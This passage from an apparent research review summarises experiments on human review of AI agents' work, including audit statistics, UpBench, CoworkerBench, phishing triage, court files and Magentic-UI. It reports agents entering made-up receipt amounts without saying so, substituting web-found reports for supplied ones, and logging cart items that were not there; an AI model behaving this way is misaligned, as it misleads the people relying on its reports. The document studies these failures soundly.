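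Cho and Sun tested this on questions about financial reports. They required 90% confidence that no more than 5% of the released answers would be wrong. With 1,000 expert judgments, the method released an average of 2.50% of answers to new questions without review. With 5,000 judgments, it released 24.17%. In both cases, about 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

The whole increase between those two figures comes from having enough evidence to approve one rule, not from better models. The rule allows up to ten attempts and releases the first answer with a perfect score of 1.00, which results in 25% of answers being released. Cho and Sun repeated the selection 30 times. With 1,000 judgments, the method approved the rule only 3 times and released nothing in the other 27, which is why the average is 2.50%. With 5,000 judgments, it approved the rule 29 times. The method needed so many judgments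 partly because perfect scores are rare, so at most about one in eight concerned this rule.

For comparison, Cho and Sun tried simpler rules that needed no expert judgments and released an answer once the verifier had given it a passing score three or five times in a row. With a passing score of 0.90 or 0.95, the rules released 77% to 87% of answers, but 5.72% to 8.17% of those were wrong, which is over the limit. With a passing score of 1.00, none of the released answers was wrong, but the rules released at most 1.30% of answers. A verifier that misreads a table once may well misread it again, so five passing scores in a row are much weaker evidence than five independent checks.

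The comparison is a little generous to the expert-based method. Someone who guessed that one perfect score was enough would have released the same 25% of answers, with the same 1.20% error rate and no expert work. But they could not have known that this was safe and a passing score of 0.95 was not. Cho and Sun tried only three passing scores, and one between 0.95 and 1.00 might have released many more answers within the limit. The study took its judgments from the benchmark's answers, which the researchers corrected, so it did not measure how long experts would take.

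The amount of expert work could be a serious obstacle. If judging an answer takes as long as reviewing one, making 5,000 judgments saves expert time overall only after about 20,700 further tasks. A team that handles 50 tasks a month would need more than 30 years to reach that point. Teams with high-volume work, such as invoice processing (covered in a later section), could reach it much sooner. An organisation whose experts already check everything could also collect many of the judgments from its normal work.

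An agent whose error rate is close to the limit needs far more judgments. In one of Cho and Sun's simulations, 600 judgments were enough when the agent's error rate was five points below the limit, but 16,300 were needed when it was one point below. The number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and the limit, and Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this. Improving the agent can therefore save expert time even if the share of work it can release stays the same.

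### How many clean audits justify dropping review

The calculation is simpler for an organisation that wants to stop reviewing one kind of task altogether. If the agent's true error rate were p, the chance of finding no errors in k randomly chosen results would be (1 − p)^k. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, the organisation needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires checking about 3/p results and finding no errors.

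A tolerable error rate of 5% therefore requires 59 clean audits, 1% requires 299 and 0.1% requires 2,995. The 352 drafts in Lijo's example came from the same formula. If the audits find one error, the organisation can continue only if its plan allowed for one from the start. A 1% limit then requires 473 audits in total instead of 299.

A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 audits without an error. Even an agent with an error rate of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time.

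The formula also assumes that the auditors find every error. If they find only 80%, a 1% limit requires 373 clean audits. A later section covers how often reviewers miss errors in practice.

### When the tasks change

An audit is evidence only about the agent and tasks it covered. Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only while both models stay the same and new tasks resemble those in the pilot. Chatrath and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change to the agent, its tools or its mix of cases. Since AI companies release new models every few months, an organisation that always upgrades to the latest one may have to keep repeating its tests.

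*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, rules out loosening the threshold if the new agent narrowly fails, because the threshold would then depend on the cases meant to test it. To use a looser threshold, the organisation would need fresh test cases.

Gradual changes are harder to notice. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a new kind of client lowers the accuracy of the released results from 92% to 85%, while the agent's confidence stays the same. Overall accuracy falls from 92.9% to 88.0%. The review rate stays at 30%, and reviewers see nothing unusual because all the additional errors are in results nobody checks.

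To find these errors, somebody has to keep checking a random sample of the released results. A 5% sample is 35 checks per 1,000 results. On average, these checks would turn up about 3 errors before the change and 5 after it, too small a difference to notice. Over 10,000 results, they would turn up 28 before and about 53 after, which is a clear warning, but by then hundreds of additional errors would have escaped.

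### When reviewers see only the hardest cases

The formula for R uses a fixed value for h, the accuracy of results after review. But a better signal sends reviewers a harder set of cases. In the example, the agent is right on only 52% of the results sent to reviewers, compared with 80% of all results. If people find the same cases difficult, reviewers who would normally get 95% right might get only 85% right. Overall accuracy would then be 89.9% instead of 92.9%, and the better signal would lose more than a third of its advantage.

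Selecting which results to send can also give reviewers a very different mix of cases from the full set. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, studied systems that pass uncertain images to a person. Three of these systems passed on about 10% of a set of chest X-rays, but between 38% and 48% of the X-rays with the rarer diagnosis.

The researchers then had 226 people each sort 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants whose images came mostly from one category made more mistakes on that category than those who saw an even mix. They probably expected more variety and began to doubt correct answers after giving the same one many times. The participants were not experts and were not checking an AI's work, so the effect may be larger or smaller in an office. The result is still a reason to doubt that h stays the same when the selection rule changes.

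Selecting which results to send may also make reviewers better at finding errors. Pesenti and colleagues cite earlier research on airport security and breast-cancer screening, in which people missed more of what they were looking for when it was rare. In the example, 48% of the results sent to reviewers contain an error, compared with 20% of all results, so reviewers might stay more alert.

Since the effect could go either way, an organisation should measure h on the cases its reviewers actually receive. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends recording how often reviewers accept the system's errors, and how often they "correct" results that were already right. The organisation could also mix the random sample of high-confidence results into the reviewers' queue without marking them. Reviewers would then get more varied cases, and the organisation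 would find out how many errors it is releasing.

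## Experiments comparing agents alone with agents helped by people

Few experiments compare an agent working alone with the same agent helped by people. In those that do, help from people raised the success rate by ten or twenty percentage points on some tasks, but the best agents did better alone on others.

### One round of feedback on freelance jobs

The most direct test comes from Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three AI agents 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that clients had posted on the site and freelancers had completed for pay. The examples Upwork has published include requests for an Italian-language web page about airport parking and for five or six screens for a booking app.

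Highly rated freelancers wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria for each job. A job counted as complete only if the work passed every criterion labelled "critical" or "important". The freelancers graded each agent's first attempt and commented on each criterion. If the attempt failed, the agent usually received the comments and tried once more. The job counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

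| Agent's model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Relative gain | Retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 128 (39.8%) | 165 (51.2%) | 29% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 (19.9%) | 104 (32.3%) | 63% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 63 (19.6%) | 108 (33.5%) | 71% | 19% |

Rabinovich (2025), Upwork's head of AI, advertised a gain of "up to 70%" in *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost*. This figure is the relative gain for GPT-5, which completed 63 of the 322 jobs alone and 108 after feedback. That is an increase of 71%, but only 14 percentage points, and GPT-5 still failed two thirds of the jobs. Claude completed by far the most jobs both with and without feedback, but its relative gain was the smallest because it started from a higher base.

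The gains also varied a lot by type of work. Engineering and architecture accounted for 21 of the 40 jobs Gemini gained, but only 4 of Claude's 37. Some categories were small, with only 14 jobs in data science and 12 in translation. VentureBeat highlighted Claude's jump from 64% to 93% in data science, but four successful retries produced the whole increase.

Claude also received a second round of feedback. Yi and colleagues estimated from its results that completion would level off at about 57% with more rounds. But they fitted three unknowns to three data points, and warn that the estimate is very uncertain.

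### What the extra jobs cost

An agent took 3.6 minutes per job alone and 14.5 minutes with human guidance, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. VentureBeat puts the expert's work at about 20 minutes per round of feedback. That is longer than 14.5 minutes, so the 14.5-minute figure probably covers only the agent's running time. A job with one round of feedback would then take about 35 minutes, plus any wait for a reviewer.

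Yi and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a more reliable method is worth its extra cost:

V* = (c_H − c_L) / (s_H − s_L)

Here c_H and s_H are the cost and success rate of the more reliable method, and c_L and s_L are those of the cheaper one. The more reliable method is worth its extra cost if the client values a finished job at more than V*. The formula is the same as the one for the break-even error cost in an earlier section, but in dollars instead of minutes.

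Suppose a review costs $20, which is 20 minutes at $60 an hour, and ignore the small cost of running the model. Someone has to check all 322 first attempts to find the failures, which costs $6,440. Review adds 37 completed jobs with Claude and 45 with GPT-5, so V* is about $174 for Claude and $143 for GPT-5.

These figures leave out the cost of grading the second attempts, which is needed to know which of them passed. At another $20 for each retried job, V* rises to about $260 for Claude and $248 for GPT-5. Upwork reports that 90% of the jobs had budgets between $10 and $200, so for most of them a full cycle of review and retry would pay for itself only if the client valued the job at well above its price.

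The formula treats a failed job as worth nothing, but a faulty translation or spreadsheet can do harm. If a failure causes D dollars of harm, the review pays when V + D is greater than V*. With V* at $174, checking Claude's work on a $100 job makes sense if a failure would do more than $74 of harm.

The formula also leaves out what the client learns from a check. Suppose a client hires a freelancer whenever the agent's draft fails. Checking Claude's first draft then saves the freelancer's fee 39.8% of the time, so a $20 check saves money on average if the fee is above about $50. With GPT-5, the fee would have to be above about $102. By this calculation, checking is worthwhile for many more jobs, because it mainly identifies the drafts that need no more work.

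### How much of the gain came from the feedback

In UpBench, the completion rate could only rise or stay the same, because jobs that passed the first time kept their pass and only failed jobs went back to the agent. In an office, a reviewer also sees work that is already right and may make it worse.

The agents also got a second try, which might have helped even without feedback. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run second attempts without comments, so they cannot separate the two effects. Results from *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a second try can help a great deal. The benchmark placed agents in a simulated company for a working day and ran each task several times with no feedback in between. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, passed about 68% of tasks on a single run and about 80% on at least one of two runs. That 12-point gain is as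 large as the one Claude made on UpBench with an expert's help.

The tasks and models differ, so this does not prove that the feedback on UpBench was useless. But a client might get much of the gain by running the agent twice. Somebody would still have to work out which attempt was right, but not explain what was wrong with the other.

Inconsistent grading could also have inflated the gain. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often two graders would agree about the same attempt. In CoworkerBench, pairs of reviewers independently read the same run and agreed only 74% of the time on whether it passed. If UpBench's graders were similarly inconsistent, they wrongly failed some jobs at first and passed them the second time. Nobody regraded the jobs that passed the first time, so any that should have failed still counted as successes.

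The reviewers also had the rubric that decided the final grade, which most office reviewers lack, so they could tell the agent exactly which criteria it had missed. Barres and colleagues found that this kind of knowledge helps AI reviewers a lot. Astra 6.2 reached the same verdict as the benchmark's own AI judge in 178 of 180 cases when it had the list of checks for each task. When five models had to decide without the list whether an agent had handled its day well, four of them rejected only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. People might do better, but they too would have to work out what the client would object to before they could give useful feedback.

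Other features of the experiment probably made the feedback look less useful than it could be. Yi and colleagues kept the agents basic and gave them no access to the web. One of Upwork's sample jobs is to make a spreadsheet of every bank listed on a particular website, and an expert's comments could not help an agent that cannot open the site. Another is to find marketing contacts at American app companies. People Managing People reports that the agent failed this job both alone and with expert guidance.

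Upwork has a commercial interest in the result, since it earns its money from people's work. Rabinovich wrote that the findings validated the company's "core thesis" that humans and AI would work together. But Yi and colleagues, who also work there, list most of these weaknesses themselves. The safest reading of UpBench is that review plus a second attempt completed 11 to 14 more jobs per hundred, and that it is unknown how much of the gain came from good advice, second chances or inconsistent grading.

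### People who work alongside the agent

In UpBench, the expert commented only after the agent had finished. Researchers had already built several systems that let people step in earlier. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described in the first section, got 30.3% of tasks right alone on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and 51.9% with help from a simulated user. That user was another AI model with extra information about each task, so the gain partly measures the value of information the agent did not have. (A later section covers whether real people notice the prototype's mistakes.)

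CowPilot, a browser tool released in 2025, let a person take over from a web agent at any step. In trials on five common websites, the pair succeeded 95% of the time, and the person carried out 15.2% of the steps. In Collaborative Gym, another system from the same period, people worked with agents on shared documents and judged the results. They preferred the joint work to a fully autonomous agent's in 86% of comparisons on travel planning, 74% on data tables and 66% on literature reviews. Both systems used models that are now old, and later agents would probably need less help.

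Newer agents still had trouble with messy office folders. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated workspaces with thousands of files, including obsolete drafts and several versions of the same report. In one task, the agent had to find nine relevant files and use them to write a global product strategy. The best agent passed about 60% of the rubric items across 100 tasks. Twenty experts, who could use agents as tools, passed 80.7%.

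The agents' average score fell by about 16 points from the easy tasks to the hard ones, while the score of the experts working with agents barely changed. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the experts' understanding of how files relate to one another, such as which version of a report replaced which. Experts with agents beat these agents alone by 20 points, but the study had no group of experts working without agents, so the experts might have done just as well by themselves.

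In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 freelancers working alone and four agent systems on the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two versions of an open-source agent cost $0.94 and $2.39 to run. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and their running costs do not include paying anyone to check the work.

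Some of the failures would be hard to spot in a finished file. One agent could not read a set of scanned receipts, so it entered plausible made-up amounts in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another could not extract the figures from the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies.

Wang and colleagues also report that a person and an agent working together were 68.7% faster than the person working alone. This figure comes from a demonstration on data-analysis work that one of the agents, Manus, had already failed because it got stuck looking for the files. In the second run, a person found and gathered the files, and Manus then completed the analysis correctly.

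The demonstration shows a sensible way to divide the work, but it cannot support a general claim about efficiency. The researchers knew from the first run exactly where the agent needed help. In an ordinary office, someone would first have to find this out, and the time spent on failed runs and diagnosis would count too. The 68.7% also refers to completing the analysis, so it may leave out the time the person spent gathering files.

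In the recordings, freelancers who chose to use AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who chose to hand it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. The slowdown is weak evidence that delegating a whole task takes longer. Judging by the published shares, only about three of the 48 freelancers did so, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these people knew less about the work to begin with.

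### Agents that outperform the people helping them

More recent agents can beat people who have an AI assistant. In CoworkerBench, the agent does one person's job for a day and deals with colleagues played by other AI models. It is graded on what it must and must not do. In one task, the agent is a television programming director and has to reschedule a programme. It should update the listings and tell the newsroom, but it must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees.

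Barres and colleagues asked 54 business professionals to work through some of the same simulated days. In the main part of the study, 21 people each did the same eight tasks, four with an AI assistant and four without. The assistant ran on Astra 6, an earlier version of the best agent, and could send messages and update calendars on the person's behalf. People passed 39.6% of the checks alone (39.1% if days with technical problems are left out) and 59.6% with the assistant. Nineteen of the 21 did better with the assistant.

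People clearly did better with the assistant, but their involvement does not seem to have improved the AI's results. Eight of the eleven agents met more of the checks alone than people did with the assistant. Working alone, Astra 6.2 met 79.1% of the checks. Astra 6, the model behind the assistant, met 70.0%, about ten points more than people did with its help.

People with the assistant did better than Astra 6 on a stricter measure, the share of days on which every check was passed. Their share was 24.4%, compared with 8.6% for Astra 6 alone and 6.2% for people alone. Astra 6 met most of the checks but nearly always failed at least one. Astra 6.2 passed every check on 54.0% of days.

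The choice of tasks probably explains much of the people's advantage over Astra 6. Barres and colleagues picked these eight tasks because they needed no specialist knowledge and models failed them mostly through poor judgment. In a second part of the study, 33 other people used the assistant on a broader set of 28 tasks. They passed every check on 19.8% of days, while Astra 6 alone did so on 46.5%.

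These results don't show what would happen if a skilled employee reviewed Astra 6's work. The participants were new to each company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time. Their assistant could not open documents or spreadsheets, although the agents working alone could. The participants' job was also to do the day's work with help, rather than to check a finished result. A fair test would have the agent complete the day's work, let a person check its actions before they took effect, and grade the work as it stood before and after that review.

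In the study, the average agent passed 95% of the checks of technical work, such as getting the figures right, while people passed 69%. On checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, the average agent passed 57% and people passed 56%. A person reviewing an agent's figures would therefore probably add little, but a person reading its emails might stop it from revealing something private. Similar scores do not guarantee that people would catch the agent's mistakes, but they might if people and agents tend to make different mistakes.

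People would also have to know when to overrule the agent, but the participants judged their own work poorly. They overestimated their scores by 27 points on average, and their estimates were unrelated to their actual scores. Only 2 of the 55 people who answered the final survey said they would trust an AI to do such a day's work unchecked. Participants may be right to want a check, but many of them would need better ways to tell good work from bad before they could do the checking.

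### When a person adds accuracy and when a person subtracts it

A reviewer can change an agent's accuracy in two ways, by repairing wrong results and by spoiling right ones. If the agent gets a share a of its results right, and the reviewer repairs a share d of the wrong results and spoils a share f of the right ones, the accuracy after review is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Human review improves accuracy if the reviewer fixes more results than they spoil, which happens when (1 − a)d is greater than af.

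A reviewer who repaired 60% of an agent's wrong results and spoiled 5% of its right ones would raise accuracy from 40% to 74%, or from 80% to 88%, but would lower it from 95% to about 93%. Once the agent is right more than about 92% of the time, it makes so few mistakes that the reviewer would spoil more results than they repaired.

In UpBench, f was zero because nobody changed the jobs that had passed. An organisation can bring f closer to zero by telling reviewers to change a result only when they can point to a specific requirement it fails. This rule works only if reviewers apply the requirements correctly, and errors that no requirement covers will go uncorrected.

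The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In one experiment, people sorted pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

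Combinations of people and AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, such as whether a review is fake. They had better results when they created something, such as a piece of text. This may be because a person who decides wrongly replaces the AI's whole answer, while a person who edits a report can add a missing paragraph and leave the rest alone. Most of the 106 experiments involved people making decisions with AI advice rather than agents carrying out long tasks.

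The agent experiments, however, fit the pattern. People helped when they had something the agent lacked, such as the extra information in Magentic-UI or the missing files in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford demonstration. In CoworkerBench, where the agents were much better than people at most of the work, people with an assistant usually did worse than the agents.

A reviewer's usefulness can also change within months. On CoworkerBench, the best score on a single run rose from about 20% for a model released in April 2026 to 68% for one released in November. With that improvement, the reviewer in the example above would add 16 points instead of 47, and could lower the score of a still better model.

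## Experiments comparing unaided people with people who check AI work

Experimental results differ widely on whether people do better checking AI work than doing the same work unaided. Programmers in METR's study were slower with AI tools, while the business professionals Barres and colleagues studied scored higher with an assistant. Three larger experiments, on suspicious emails, court files and business strategy, help explain these differences.

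### Microsoft's phishing-triage agent

Many companies ask employees to report emails that might be attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or money, known as phishing. Security analysts then separate the attacks from the harmless messages. Microsoft sells an agent that does this sorting and explains each verdict. Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, tested it with 167 professional analysts in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

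Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The control group of 52 saw them in random order, with no mention of AI. A second group of 56 started with the emails the agent had flagged and saw its verdicts and explanations. The remaining 59 got the same order as the second group but did not know that an agent had chosen it, so comparing these two groups shows how much the verdicts and explanations helped.

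Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Their verdicts were also 77% more accurate by F1 score, which rose from 0.53 to 0.93. This score combines precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious emails that are flagged).

Bono calculated both results by estimating what would have happened if analysts had reviewed only the emails the agent flagged. Microsoft's product works that way, closing any email the agent judges harmless, but analysts in the trial reviewed all 25 emails. Those emails came from a sample of 93, of which 11 were malicious, and the agent had classified all 93 correctly. An analyst who opens only the flagged emails in such a sample therefore finds an attack every time, instead of once in every eight or nine emails.

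Bono attributes 83% of the productivity gain to this shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. When analysts reviewed the whole queue, those with the agent took 11% less time than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the trial is much better evidence for selective review than for checking everything an agent does.

The gain is also smaller with a less accurate agent. If the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, which is close to Microsoft's measurements on larger samples, and 20% of emails are malicious, analysts find 3.1 times as many attacks per minute instead of 6.5. Their F1 score is then 0.77, which is well above the control group's 0.53 but slightly below the 0.80 the agent would score alone. On the original sample, the agent alone scored a perfect 1.00. The analysts rejected some of the agent's false alarms, but they also dismissed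 12% of the real attacks it had flagged.

To test whether analysts accepted the agent's verdicts uncritically, Bono planted two wrong ones in each queue. One marked a harmless email as malicious, the other marked a malicious email as harmless, and both came with plausible explanations.

| Agent's verdict | Control group right | Analysts with the agent right |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 82% | 88% |
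| Harmless, correct | 65% | 86% |
| Malicious, wrong | 52% | 46% |
| Harmless, wrong | 83% | 54% |

Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the "malicious" verdicts uncritically, because they accepted the false alarms only slightly more often than the control group. They also spent 53% more time than the control group on malicious emails. But each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the test could easily have missed an increase of 15 or 20 percentage points in that rate. The result is much clearer for attacks wrongly labelled "harmless", where analysts who saw the verdict missed 46%, compared with 17% in the control group.

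Bono sees this as a reason to let the agent close the emails it clears, since analysts usually agree with it. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, to an agent with 80% precision and recall. The agent clears 882 emails, including 24 attacks. If analysts reviewed those 882 and could see the agent's verdicts, they would find about 13 of the 24 attacks but raise about 120 false alarms. At the trial's pace of just under two minutes per email, this would take them about 26 hours, or two hours for each attack found. (The published table labels the times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) A firm might well consider that time well spent, since a successful attack can do far more harm than the loss of two hours' work. If the analysts couldn't see the verdicts, they would find about 20 of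 the attacks but raise about 300 false alarms.

Microsoft has also tested an agent that suggests changes to the rules for logging in to a company's systems. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, gave 162 administrators four tasks and showed about half of them the agent's suggestions. The administrators with suggestions scored 48% higher than those without and needed 43% less time to reach the same accuracy. Their largest relative gain was in spotting missing security policies, where the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 1, which is still low. The trial did not measure over-reliance or score the agent alone, so it cannot show whether the administrators improved on the agent's suggestions.

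### Reviewing default judgments

A court can issue a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In debt-collection cases at the Los Angeles Superior Court, only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff are often the only people who check the creditor's claim. They have about four minutes to review each file, which averages 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment. The court should have refused the judgment in 4% of these cases and awarded less money in 10%.

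The researchers built an assistant that checks each file against seven legal requirements. It copies relevant quotes and tables from the file, discards any that it cannot find again in the original, and bases its recommendation on the rest. The reviewer sees the recommendation next to the quotes and can open the page each quote came from. The assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps, so it is simpler than most agents, but reviewing its work is much like reviewing an agent's.

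After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant, and had up to ten minutes per case. The researchers compared 204 pairs of reviews, each pairing a student who had the assistant with one who did not. On average, students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 25.9% less time per requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
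|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88%* | 34%* |
| Balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95%* | 30%* |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92%* | 31%* |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30%* |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24%* |

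\* Statistically significant difference from students alone.

The assistant saved a statistically significant amount of time on five requirements, between 24% and 34%. Accuracy rose significantly for only three. Each of these three requires searching many pages for one fact, such as a date. The assistant finds the page, and the student can quickly confirm the fact. It saved less time on the chain of owners, which takes more reasoning even with the right documents, and on proof of the debtor's agreement, which is usually in a predictable place.

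On the last requirement, students using the assistant caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for more than the complaint allowed, compared with 11 without it. They also rejected slightly more valid requests, so overall accuracy barely changed.

Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, which could be due to chance. They accepted some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have rejected, but corrected most of the assistant's errors. There is no break-even error cost, because students with the assistant were both faster and more accurate than unaided students.

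The students had more time per case and a clearer checklist than court staff, and both probably helped the unaided group. But court staff have much more practice. Worledge and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reason to run a trial in a real court.

### The consulting experiment of 2023

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some could use GPT-4, then the leading model, through a chat window. Today's models are far more capable, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest as a test of AI, but it is still a clear example of people working faster and less accurately with AI.

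About half of the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe, which GPT-4 could help with. Those who used it worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher. The rest of the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, a task the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed those details.

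On this task, unaided consultants were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. A third group, which had GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts, was right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes.

The third group saved 11.5 minutes per task compared with the unaided consultants, but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks. Using GPT-4 therefore saved this group time overall only if each extra wrong answer took less than 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes, to put right. For the group without the course, the limit is 6.8/0.139, or about 49 minutes. Lijo's figure of 48 minutes, mentioned earlier, covers both groups. Just redoing the case by hand takes about 38 minutes, and a client who had already invested in the wrong brand would lose far more.

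The wrong recommendations would also have been hard for a manager to spot. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness. Consultants without GPT-4 averaged 5.9 out of 10, while those with GPT-4 and the course averaged 7.3. Among the wrong recommendations, those written with GPT-4 also scored higher.

Harvard Business School blames over-reliance on the AI. That seems likely, but Lijo points out that people who trusted GPT-4 no more than was warranted might also have checked very little if a mistake had few consequences for them. The experiment did affect the consultants' standing at work, but nobody was going to invest in the brand they chose.

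### Why the results differ

The court and consulting tasks differ most in how easily a person can check the answer. A law student can confirm the date of a payment by reading one line, but a consultant could confirm GPT-4's choice of brand only by reading the interviews and redoing much of the analysis, which was most of the original task. When a proper check takes nearly as long as the work, anyone who saves a lot of time has probably skipped part of the check.

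Reviewers can check more quickly when the tool points to its evidence. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting of the original text cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) asked 13 research coordinators to extract details from clinical-trial plans. The coordinators were more accurate and at least 40% faster with an AI tool that cites sections of the plan. The three researchers work for the company that built the tool.

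People can also check an agent's work by inspecting a record of its steps. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people judged whether an agent had completed an office task correctly. Those who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 cases, compared with 4 of 8 for those who also inspected the agent's workflow. The samples are tiny, and people chose how to check, so those who inspected the workflow may simply have been more careful.

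Links to evidence help a reviewer check what the AI found, but they don't help the reviewer notice what it missed. GPT-4 could have cited every cell in the consultants' spreadsheet correctly and still recommended the wrong brand, because the clue was in the interviews.

The third difference is whether the task is within the AI's ability. The phishing agent was more accurate than unaided analysts, and the court assistant was at least slightly more accurate than unaided students on every requirement. In both cases, people who followed the AI usually improved. On the brand task, unaided consultants were usually right and GPT-4 was wrong, so following it made them less accurate. This is an exception to the pattern in the 106 experiments described earlier, where people and AI together usually did well if the people were better than the AI. That pattern depends on people knowing when to overrule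 the AI, and the consultants had no sign from the brand task that they should.

Even when review improves the work, it may not save time. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned 21 physicians at Kyoto University Hospital either to edit AI drafts or to write documents themselves, and 17 of them completed the study. Discharge summaries, which take over seven minutes by hand, took 59 seconds less with AI. Referrals, which take about three minutes, took 53 seconds more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Specialists rated the edited drafts highest, at 7.8 out of 10 for summaries and 8.0 for referrals, compared with 6.9 and 6.8 for the physicians' own documents and 6.0 and 5.3 for unedited drafts. (For summaries, the advantage over the physicians' own work could be chance.)

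The researchers suspect that referrals took longer because physicians rewrote the rigid template in their own style. A draft also saves less writing time when the document is short, and the physician still has to read it and compare it with the patient's record.

Many of these trials are too small to detect a moderate time saving. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, people extracted data from papers on infectious diseases in 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 minutes without it. Every answer was right in both conditions. The difference in time is compatible with AI saving as much as 17 minutes or adding as much as 1.5. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered questions about patients in an average of 9.45 minutes with an AI summary and 10.30 minutes without one. That difference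 was not significant either.

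## Experiments on whether reviewers notice an agent's mistakes

In three recent sets of experiments, people reviewing an agent's work missed about half of its mistakes, although most reviewers made some effort to check. They also tended to be confident in the faulty work they approved.

### Pizza, recipes and aquarium tickets

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described in the first section, keeps a record of what it does on the web. Users can read each action and open screenshots of the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether this record helps people find mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

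In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might if they had other work to do. The tasks were to order a Hawaiian pizza, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

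In the faulty pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetiser section, even though its heading was visible on the screen. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. Only two people in the study noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

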